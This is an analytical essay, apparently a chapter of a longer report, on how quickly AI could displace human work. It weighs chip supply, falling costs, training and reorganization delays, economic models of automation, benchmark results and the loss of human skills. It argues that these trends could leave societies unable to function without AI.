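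Manufacturers cannot fix this shortage quickly. Analysts cited in TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect the supply of high-bandwidth memory to cover only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027, and the chairman of the South Korean SK Group expects the shortage to last through 2030. Manufacturers can divert little supply from other products. Epoch AI found that four chip designers took more than 90% of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor in 2025.

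Electricity also limits how many copies can run. The testing company Artificial Analysis now ranks AI hardware by the number of agents it can run per megawatt. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run many more agents per megawatt than the previous generation, so a data centre that upgrades to them can run more copies on the same power supply.

But computing capacity can grow very fast even during a shortage. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the one million copies in the example would become five million in about sixteen months, if the occupation kept its share of the chips. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, because of improvements beyond raw computing power, and at the rate Li gives in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the same increase would take about a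 year. However, Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the total will probably grow more slowly than it has.

The leading AI companies can also expand somewhat by taking over computing capacity that others now use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. Epoch AI pointed out that once these companies have bought up much more of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

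Falling costs weaken the protection that scarce chips give to workers. Across five benchmarks, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, AI work that costs $26 an hour today would cost $2 an hour in a year. Under Hanson's assumption about computer prices, a $40 wage would take almost nine years to fall to $2. At the rate Epoch AI reports, it would take about fourteen months. Benchmarks are tidier than jobs, and the costs of checking and correcting the work may fall far less. Still, a hospital does not need the best model to do its billing. Once some model is good enough, scarcity of the best models protects billing clerks only until that level of ability becomes cheap.

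Software can spread almost instantly, but factory workers have to build each robot from physical components, as Epoch AI noted in a study of how fast robot production could grow. The copying argument therefore applies much more strongly to the hospital's billing office than to its cleaners.

### Would anyone want so many copies?

Chip supply could also exceed demand. Li and Bye calculated that if a fifth of the capacity in their main estimate were used for paid work at current prices, it would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. Unless customers want several times more AI than that trend implies, prices will have to fall or chips will sit idle. The shortage Epoch described in May could still become a surplus if demand stops growing tenfold.

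A glut of copies would be bad for investors, but it would not save many jobs. A hospital has a fixed number of patients, and so a fixed number of claims, however cheap billing gets. It may need only ten copies to process them, but those ten can still replace all forty clerks. Limited demand is a good reason to doubt that the economy would double every month, but it would do little to prevent displacement, because it limits how many copies are used without reserving any of the work for people.

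Hanson raised a better objection, that many identical workers may do badly in trades that reward creativity. A thousand copies of one novelist might write a thousand similar novels. In a report published by Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. For these reasons, ten thousand copies added later may be worth far less than the first ten.

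Much ordinary work, such as hospital billing, does not require original ideas, and a copy that works for one hospital is no less useful because another hospital uses an identical copy. Hanson thought sameness could even be an advantage in contract law, since a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the next. The more serious problem with sameness is that every copy may have the same flaw. Users can give copies different instructions and information, which restores some variety, though probably less than there is among people with different lives.

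Hanson also argued that delaying uploads would make their arrival more sudden, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The same could happen with AI. If models remain slightly too unreliable for most office jobs until 2028, companies will have installed a very large number of chips by then, and a modest software improvement could make all of them useful for those jobs at once. Those chips will already be doing other work, so their owners would still have to decide that replacing office staff was more profitable. But they would not have to wait for new factories, and the main delay would be the time the copies needed to learn each job.

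## How training time slows adoption

Training time is the time a worker, human or AI, needs to learn a particular job before being productive in it. People who say that AI will spread slowly often mix up three delays. A hospital that buys an AI billing system has to wait while the AI learns how that hospital bills. It also has to reorganize the office, because procedures designed for forty clerks make little sense for ten copies of an AI and a supervisor. The displaced clerks need time to learn other work. Better AI would shorten some of these delays much more than others.

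### How an AI learns a particular job

Hanson expected uploads to learn quickly from books, since a simulated brain could run faster than a biological one. Learning from colleagues would at first take about as long as it does for people, because the colleagues would be human and the work would move at human speed. Work could speed up once uploads filled a workplace, so the first uploads to enter a trade would take the longest to train.

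Much of what colleagues pass on is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and is learned by working beside someone who has it. An experienced billing clerk knows that one surgeon always forgets to record the anaesthetic, and that one insurer pays sooner if someone phones first.

A newly installed model has no information about either of these things. Ordinary use does not change a model's trained file, so a copy that has processed ten thousand claims has no more information than it had on its first day, apart from notes that it or its users have saved for it to read later. The hospital can pay for further training on its own records, which does change the file, but it needs enough good examples and someone to check the result.

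Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the forecasting debate, says that future systems might learn on the job in ways that existing AI cannot, and gives this as one reason to expect rapid adoption. Good notes arguably provide most of the benefit already, as they do when a hospital clerk leaves, but they contain only what somebody noticed and could put into words. Epoch AI's finding that no model met the standard for its own staff fits the view that notes are not enough, although weak judgement would produce the same scores as weak memory.

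### One training bill or forty

An AI developer pays once to train a model for a job and then copies it, whereas employers pay to train each worker, including replacements for those who leave.

Suppose that training an AI to do hospital billing in general costs $5 million, and that training it on one hospital's procedures costs another $30,000. No single hospital would pay the full amount, but if a thousand hospitals split the $5 million, each pays $35,000 in total. If training a clerk costs $20,000 in wages and a supervisor's time, a hospital with forty clerks has spent $800,000, and it spends another $20,000 each time it replaces a clerk who retires. When insurers revise their codes, every clerk has to learn the changes, whereas the AI can be updated once for all the hospitals that use it.

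Copying does not reduce the $30,000, because each hospital has its own surgeons and insurers. But the thousand hospitals can teach their copies at the same time. With enough technicians to help, three months of local learning would delay the whole industry by about three months.

Training time therefore usually postpones replacement rather than preventing it. A trade that no AI has learned is safe only until someone expects the savings across all its employers to exceed the cost of training. Jobs that very few people do are the exception, because the training cost can't be spread across many employers. For example, the only person who maintains a hospital's thirty-year-old payroll program may keep that job until the program is scrapped.

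### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Reorganizing work around a new machine can take far longer than teaching people to use it. The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example. His *Computer and Dynamo* compared computers with electric generators to explain why so much new technology had done so little for measured productivity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on his work, only 3% of American homes used electric lighting in 1900, two decades after the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

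In a typical steam-powered factory, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. When owners first bought electric motors, they put them where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found the motors in the basement near the old engines, with one motor driving 1,200 looms.

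Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. That last step removed the heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. By 1929 electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

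David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow electrification of American factories mainly to the old factories still working too well to be worth replacing. Power from the utilities also stayed fairly expensive until the First World War. Productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Electricity contributed to this, as did the rising cost of labour. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently.

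The history also bears on dependence, which David did not set out to study, because the rearrangement of factories that finally produced the large gains also removed the old way of working. The Taftville mill could probably have gone back to steam within weeks because the engines' shafts and belts were still there, but a single-storey factory with a motor on every machine could not. Similarly, a hospital whose clerks use AI to draft claims can drop the AI tomorrow and work more slowly, but a hospital that has redesigned billing to need no clerks cannot. By this reasoning, a country where most firms have merely added AI to their old procedures is still at an early stage of dependence, however many of them use it.

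### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing work around AI costs money before it saves any. In the year of the changeover, ten of the hospital's forty clerks might stop sending claims and instead write down the billing rules and check the AI's drafts. The hospital pays the same wages but sends out a quarter fewer claims, so its measured productivity falls by a quarter. It has also produced a valuable set of tested procedures, which national statistics mostly don't count as an investment. When the procedures start to save money, the statistics therefore show a gain with no apparent cause.

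Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Economists usually measure productivity growth as the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. If firms are building assets that nobody counts, this calculation understates productivity growth at first and overstates it later, so a graph of the error dips and then rises, like a letter J.

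Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the uncounted assets. If investors value a company's computers at much more than they cost, the difference may reflect the procedures and trained staff that go with them. In the version of *The Productivity J-Curve* published in 2021, this adjustment for computer hardware and software put the level of American productivity 15.9% above the official figure for the end of 2017. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so some of that 15.9% may not come from better procedures.

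The J-curve is easy to misuse in arguments about AI. A firm whose AI project will raise productivity in five years looks the same in the first year as a firm whose project never will. Weak productivity figures therefore neither refute nor support a prediction of large gains.

### Retraining the people

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the MIT economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee claimed after the 2008 financial crisis that high unemployment in the United States was partly due to computers replacing workers faster than the workers could train for jobs that computers could not yet do. The unemployment rate later fell to about 3.5% at the end of 2019, even as computers kept improving, so the recession was probably the larger cause. Comparing the speed of replacement with the speed of retraining is still useful, because general-purpose AI could change both. For example, a model might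 learn bookkeeping before a clerk finishes a two-year bookkeeping qualification.

This delay does little to slow adoption, because the hospital must wait for its AI to learn and its office to change, but not for its clerks to find other jobs. The clerks' difficulties slow adoption only if unions, voters or courts act on them. Successful retraining is good for the clerk, but it slightly weakens the hospital's fallback capacity (the people, knowledge and equipment that could do the work if the AI were gone), because a clerk who has settled into another career is harder to call back than one who is still looking for work.

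### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% had by late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

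On the new question, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the official data. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. If the national share kept rising at this pace, half of businesses would be using AI by late 2029, though new technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption than at the start. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50. The series may have broken again on 19 October, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its questions.

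Other sources give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them, which measure different things. The payments company Ramp counts each business customer that paid for an AI product during the month. The consultancy McKinsey asks individuals about their organisations, and 36% of them work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

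| Source | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, charted by Kent Applied | US businesses, September–October 2026 | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, cited by Benaich | US businesses that use Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executives say the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
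| McKinsey, cited by Benaich | Respondents in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

All of these measure reliance, and fairly shallow reliance. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% of users relied on it only to help people with tasks. When the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no change.

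*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also contains a result that fits the history of the factories. Firms that had put AI into more of their functions and invested more in their operations were more likely to report job losses. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job losses once the researchers controlled for those differences. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that jobs disappear when a firm reorganizes its work, and that giving every worker a chatbot changes much less.

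Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms said they planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, slightly below the 24.6% that followed in the autumn. This record gives some weight to the forecasts executives gave Yotzov and colleagues, which were that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, far from mass replacement. But it is easier to predict whether a firm will buy a tool than what the tool will do, especially while the tools are improving quickly.

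Employees can try a chatbot without a committee's approval, and they have adopted AI faster than their employers. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), published by a company that sells AI, 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% two years earlier, and the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

### From written code to finished software

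Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so software is the best field for seeing what happens once AI can do a job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many people who now appear not to use AI use it privately.

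With the full set of tools, including agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that other people can install).

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with the same kind of formula that gives the removal loss. Let A be the factor by which AI multiplies output at one stage, and θ the weight of that output in the next stage, where people also have to contribute effort. The next stage's output then grows by this factor:

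G = [θ·A^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, multiplying the code by 17 raises the output of the next stage by 26%. An infinite amount of code would also raise it by 26%, because the only remaining limit is the time people have to check the code and fit it together. The formula assumes that people do not shift effort between stages. Developers can spend less time writing and more time reviewing, so the true limit is less strict.

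This 0.25 describes how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of reviewers. The study does not measure how well people could write the code themselves if the AI disappeared, so the figure does not belong in the earlier table of removal losses.

The gains were smaller still when measured by use. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found that new apps became more common in three of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, which could account for much of the benefit.

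GitHub introduced its own autonomous agent only in May 2025, so the study covers about a year of work with such tools. The results resemble those at the Taftville mill, where a powerful new motor drove the old shafts. If software companies redesign their work around AI, more of the gain may reach the finished product. Under the formula, the largest change would come if AI output no longer needed human review, because the limit would then disappear. But review is also the main reason people still read the code, so without it they would lose much of their ability to take the work back.

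### The case for slow diffusion, and the reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best-known case that AI will take a long time to transform the economy. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word allows for large effects. They separate the invention of a technology from innovation, which turns it into useful products, and diffusion, its spread through society. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool in large numbers is diffusion. Narayanan adds in presentation slides that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful.

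On this view, a sudden jump in AI ability need not cause a sudden change in employment, because regulators still have to approve the product, lawyers have to settle who is liable for its mistakes, and managers have to change how people work. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Models improved greatly during the year, but the share of American businesses using them rose by only about seven percentage points.

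Their opponents expect AI to remove the obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, the idea that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation, solve problems with their own deployment and learn on the job. Past inventions could do none of this. An electric motor, for example, could not redesign the factory that used it. The survey also mentions that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but this is weaker evidence because people can sign up for a free website without reorganising their work. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more convincingly that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

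AI could most plausibly shorten the time it needs to learn a job, because that depends on the technology itself. A system that could learn a billing office's habits by watching it for a week would nearly eliminate that delay. AI could also speed up part of the reorganization by writing the new procedures and moving the old records, but it cannot make an insurer sign a new contract sooner. A hospital could avoid some of this work by closing its billing office and hiring a new company that never had clerks, just as some manufacturers got electric factories by building new ones. Office procedures also become outdated faster than factory buildings, so billing will probably not take the forty years that factories took to electrify, though surgery or air traffic control perhaps could.

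AI is least likely to help with retraining people, even if it is an excellent teacher. An AI tutor might get a clerk through a bookkeeping course in half the time, but that would help the clerk little if the same progress let AI take over bookkeeping in a quarter of the time.

### Whether delay prevents dependence

Electricity took nearly half a century to spread through American factories, and by the end most of them could not run without it. Slow adoption did not leave them with a fallback. Devine found that some older plants kept their overhead shafts until the 1960s, but used electric motors to turn them.

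A long changeover can even leave fewer trained people to call on. If a region's billing clerks were spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and hospitals stopped hiring new ones when the changeover began, seven-eighths of the original clerks would still be under 65 after a five-year changeover, but only a quarter would be after a thirty-year one. In practice, hospitals that adopt late would keep hiring for some time, so a slow changeover would leave somewhat more clerks than this. But a profession that shrinks only through retirement can disappear without the layoffs that would alert the public.

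Dependence can also develop while adoption figures are low. A firm that uses AI only for billing looks like a cautious adopter in the Census data, but if it has let its billing clerks go, it can run out of cash when the system fails. Staff can come to rely on AI before their employer formally adopts it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found workers using AI in firms that had not done so.

Delay gives a hospital or a government time to find out which functions have no fallback and address the gaps while experienced people are still at work. Governments may prefer to shorten that time. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argues that in past technological revolutions, power shifted towards the countries that spread a new technology most widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented it. A government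 that accepts this argument has a reason to treat every delay as a weakness.

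## How much of the work AI could end up doing

Whether it spreads quickly or slowly, AI could stop after taking over a tenth of all work, or continue until almost nothing is left for people. Economists study this by dividing jobs into tasks. Many tasks complement one another, so doing more of one achieves little without doing more of the others. A bottleneck task limits total output even when the other tasks are done well.

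### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a firm surveys houses for prospective buyers. Each survey consists of ten one-hour tasks. Nine are desk work, such as checking planning records, and the tenth is walking round the house. The firm has 100 employees, so it finishes ten surveys an hour.

AI then learns the nine desk tasks, and the firm can run as many copies as it likes. If the desk staff stop working, output stays at ten surveys an hour, because only ten people visit houses. The firm can raise output to 100 an hour by sending the other 90 out as well. If buyers want only ten surveys an hour however cheap they are, the firm keeps ten people and lets 90 go. In both cases, nobody at the firm does desk work any more.

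At the earlier example's prices of $2 an hour for a copy and $40 for a person, a survey that used to cost $400 now costs $58. The copies do nine-tenths of the work for $18, less than a third of that. Losing the copies would cut output by 90% if the staff could immediately resume the desk work, and by 100% if they had forgotten how to do it.

Spending shifts towards the work that is hardest to automate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones grow.

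### High wages in a shrinking range of jobs

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to a whole economy. In their model people do every task that machines cannot, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. The split of income between the owners of machines and workers is then:

capital income / labour income = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ, where ρ is negative

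Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the quantity of machines and L is the number of workers. More automation raises β and gives the owners of machines more of the income. But as machines accumulate, K/L rises and their products become cheap, which moves income back towards workers.

These two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, capital's share of income rises from zero to about one-third and stays there. Workers keep the rest, even as the share of tasks left to them shrinks towards zero. Everyone still has a job, and wages grow with the economy.

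This would be good for workers but would offer little protection against dependence. Nearly every trade that exists today would have lost all its workers, and this wouldn't show up in wages or unemployment. In the model, people can also move to the remaining tasks instantly, as if a billing clerk could become a nurse overnight. Aghion and colleagues admit that nobody knows enough about automation to say which of the two forces would be stronger.

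In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a newer model of this kind to American data. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from replacing slowly improving workers with quickly improving machines. These gains still arrive slowly in their model, because people remain responsible for some essential tasks. According to the essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their paper forecasts that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

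### What happens when machines are scarce

Suppose the surveying firm can get only 300 copies instead of an unlimited number. They can do the desk work for about 33 surveys an hour, so if all 100 people went out to houses, most of them would have nothing to do. The firm does best with 40 people visiting houses and 60 working at desks alongside the copies, which gives 40 surveys an hour. A person at a desk now contributes exactly as much as a copy. Since any employee can do either job, the people who visit houses can't earn more than that either. No machine can do their task, but too many people are available to do it. People would be scarce again only if the firm had more than 900 copies.

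Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found the same threshold for a whole economy. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more demanding tasks over time. Wages stay above what workers would earn with no machines as long as the automated share of tasks is below K/(K+L), where L is labour and K is capital, now measured in units that each do as much work as one person. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Wages grow until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, returning to the no-machine level by the time automation reaches the threshold.

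Wages depend on a race between automation, which makes workers less scarce, and investment in machines, which makes workers more scarce. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race. They took their two dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
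|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

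A collapse in wages would be terrible for workers, but in this model it sends some of them back into automated trades. With ten times as much capital as labour and 95% of tasks automated, the model has 45% of all workers doing tasks that machines also do. They would be a substantial fallback if the machines failed. This is doubtful in practice, because the model assumes that everyone works whatever the wage, and a hospital that had rebuilt its billing around AI would have little use for a few clerks working alongside it.

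Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. But these jobs would preserve only the skills they use, so people in a country that reserved its courts for human judges could still forget how to run its power stations.

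### Wages limited by the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo looks further ahead, to an economy with AGI and an ever-growing supply of computing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and national security. Hospitality, design and customer support may be supplementary.

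In the long run, AI systems do every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew. That work would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers to do it at almost any cost. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it isn't worth the computing power.

Wages stay above zero, because a person who does a job frees computing for something else. But, as in Hanson's growth model, no wage can exceed the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing while the population does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, while the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even billions of brains would add a negligible amount to that total.

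Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small but representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as such a group did before. Their wages outside the zone cannot be lower than that, because moving them there would then raise total output, and a competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as possible.

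Restrepo acknowledges that the argument can fail if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. The zone also needs people who can still work in the old way. His model holds the supply of each skill constant, which assumes that people keep their skills and that workers who retire are replaced. If skills faded over a generation, the zone would produce less than the old economy did, and wages could fall below their old level. The guarantee therefore depends on people keeping the ability to work without AI, which they would lose if the argument about dependence is right.

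During the transition, a shortage of computing power keeps people in their trades for longer, as the chip shortage did in the earlier example. If software limits automation instead, employment in a task drops as soon as the software can do it well enough.

Restrepo concludes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Losing the AI in that world would be more serious. People might still do some bottleneck work alongside it, but the jobs only they did would all be supplementary, meaning the economy could grow without them. A society might still need some of that work to survive. Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, for example, but a country that lost its courts would be in serious trouble.

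These economists disagree far more about wages than about how much work machines will do. Most of their scenarios assume that machines end up doing nearly all of it. Economic theory can't determine whether AI will get that far, because that depends on the technology.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The *Remote Labor Index* is the most direct test so far, at least for work done on a computer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers, including the client's instructions, the files and the finished work. The projects cover 23 categories, from architecture to data analysis, and half cost $200 or less. An AI system gets the same instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's.

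The best score had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% by mid-2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement up to mid-2026 came from giving the AI better tools and more resources. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent to criticise each draft. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. That limit is not far below the median human price of $200, so AI work of this kind was much less of a bargain than the $2 copy in the earlier example.

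AI's success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer. AI could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it struggled to transcribe music. A forecast that AI will take short jobs first and long ones later may therefore be wrong for much freelance work.

Checking the results is still a bottleneck. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed only 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client would have to open the 3D file to find out. People who do this checking keep some of their own skill, as they do when they check computer code.

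Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, so 41.3% is not the share of all work that AI can do. Staff jobs often include such work, which may be one reason AI does worse on tasks at Epoch AI than its index score suggests. AI has also improved quickly on those tasks. Hong and colleagues mention that it failed every task when their colleague Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, while the leading models have recently scored much higher on a broader set.

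Robots are further behind, and there is less evidence about them. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for its newest models, but better scores don't mean that more robots are working in hospitals. Restrepo simply assumes that computers will be able to control machines for physical work. Korinek and Suh point out that walking over uneven ground, which is effortless for people, takes a great deal of computation. If physical work stays hard to automate, the economy may look like the surveying firm for a long time, with AI doing the desk work while people visit the houses.

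Employment figures show no mass replacement of workers so far. HRD America (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, put American unemployment at 4.0%, though hiring had stalled. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that clients were asking for different combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This is roughly what one would expect if people were moving to tasks AI can't do, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone still practises the old ones.

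### A small share of the work can be essential

A society could depend heavily on AI that did very little of its work, just as rich countries depend on farming even though few of their people farm. If a country used AI only to balance its power grid, and no longer had engineers who could do it, most other work would stop if the AI failed. Jones (2026) makes a similar point about deliberate attacks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI, because growth speeds up only once nearly all of them are gone. But they may also make the risks arrive sooner, because damage to a single essential task can do great harm.

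If an AI service accounts for 2% of spending and σ is 0.5, the elasticity formula implies that an infinite supply of it would raise output by only 2%, while losing 90% of it would cut output by 15%. Bottlenecks are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make everyone rich, but losing it could still be disastrous once it does an essential task that people have stopped doing.

AI could also do most of the work while people remained able to take it back. A dishwasher does nearly all of a household's washing-up, but everyone can still wash a plate. Taking back a whole economy's work would be harder, even if nobody had forgotten how to do it, because there would be so much more of it. The surveying firm's 100 employees could return to their desks tomorrow, but they would finish ten surveys an hour instead of 100. How much harm this caused would depend on how badly people needed the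 other 90.

The Remote Labor Index therefore measures what AI can do, which is only part of what determines dependence. If the score reached 100% tomorrow, the 358 freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited would still know how to do their jobs. How long they stayed good at them would depend partly on whether they still had paid work to keep them in practice.

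## How human skills are lost and how long they take to rebuild

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, by a person or a profession, because a machine now does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), explained why it does the most damage in an emergency. An experienced operator can bring an industrial plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing back and forth. After years of watching a computer run the plant, an experienced operator may control it like an inexperienced one without realizing it. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, and handling that takes more skill than normal operation.

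Bainbridge described two problems with operators' knowledge. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, so an operator who no longer runs the plant gradually loses access to what he once knew. This knowledge also develops only through running the plant and seeing what happens, so a new operator can't learn it in a classroom. The automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have those skills. The hospital's billing office would be in the same position. The first person to supervise its AI would probably be a former clerk, but her successor would never have coded a claim.

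Monitoring an automated system is a poor substitute for doing the work. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and operators required to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

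### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different systems as the pilots arrived at an unfamiliar airport, approached the runway and climbed away from it.

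The sixteen pilots' hand flying was rusty but not poor. Only two said they ever practised after switching off both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing. Six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

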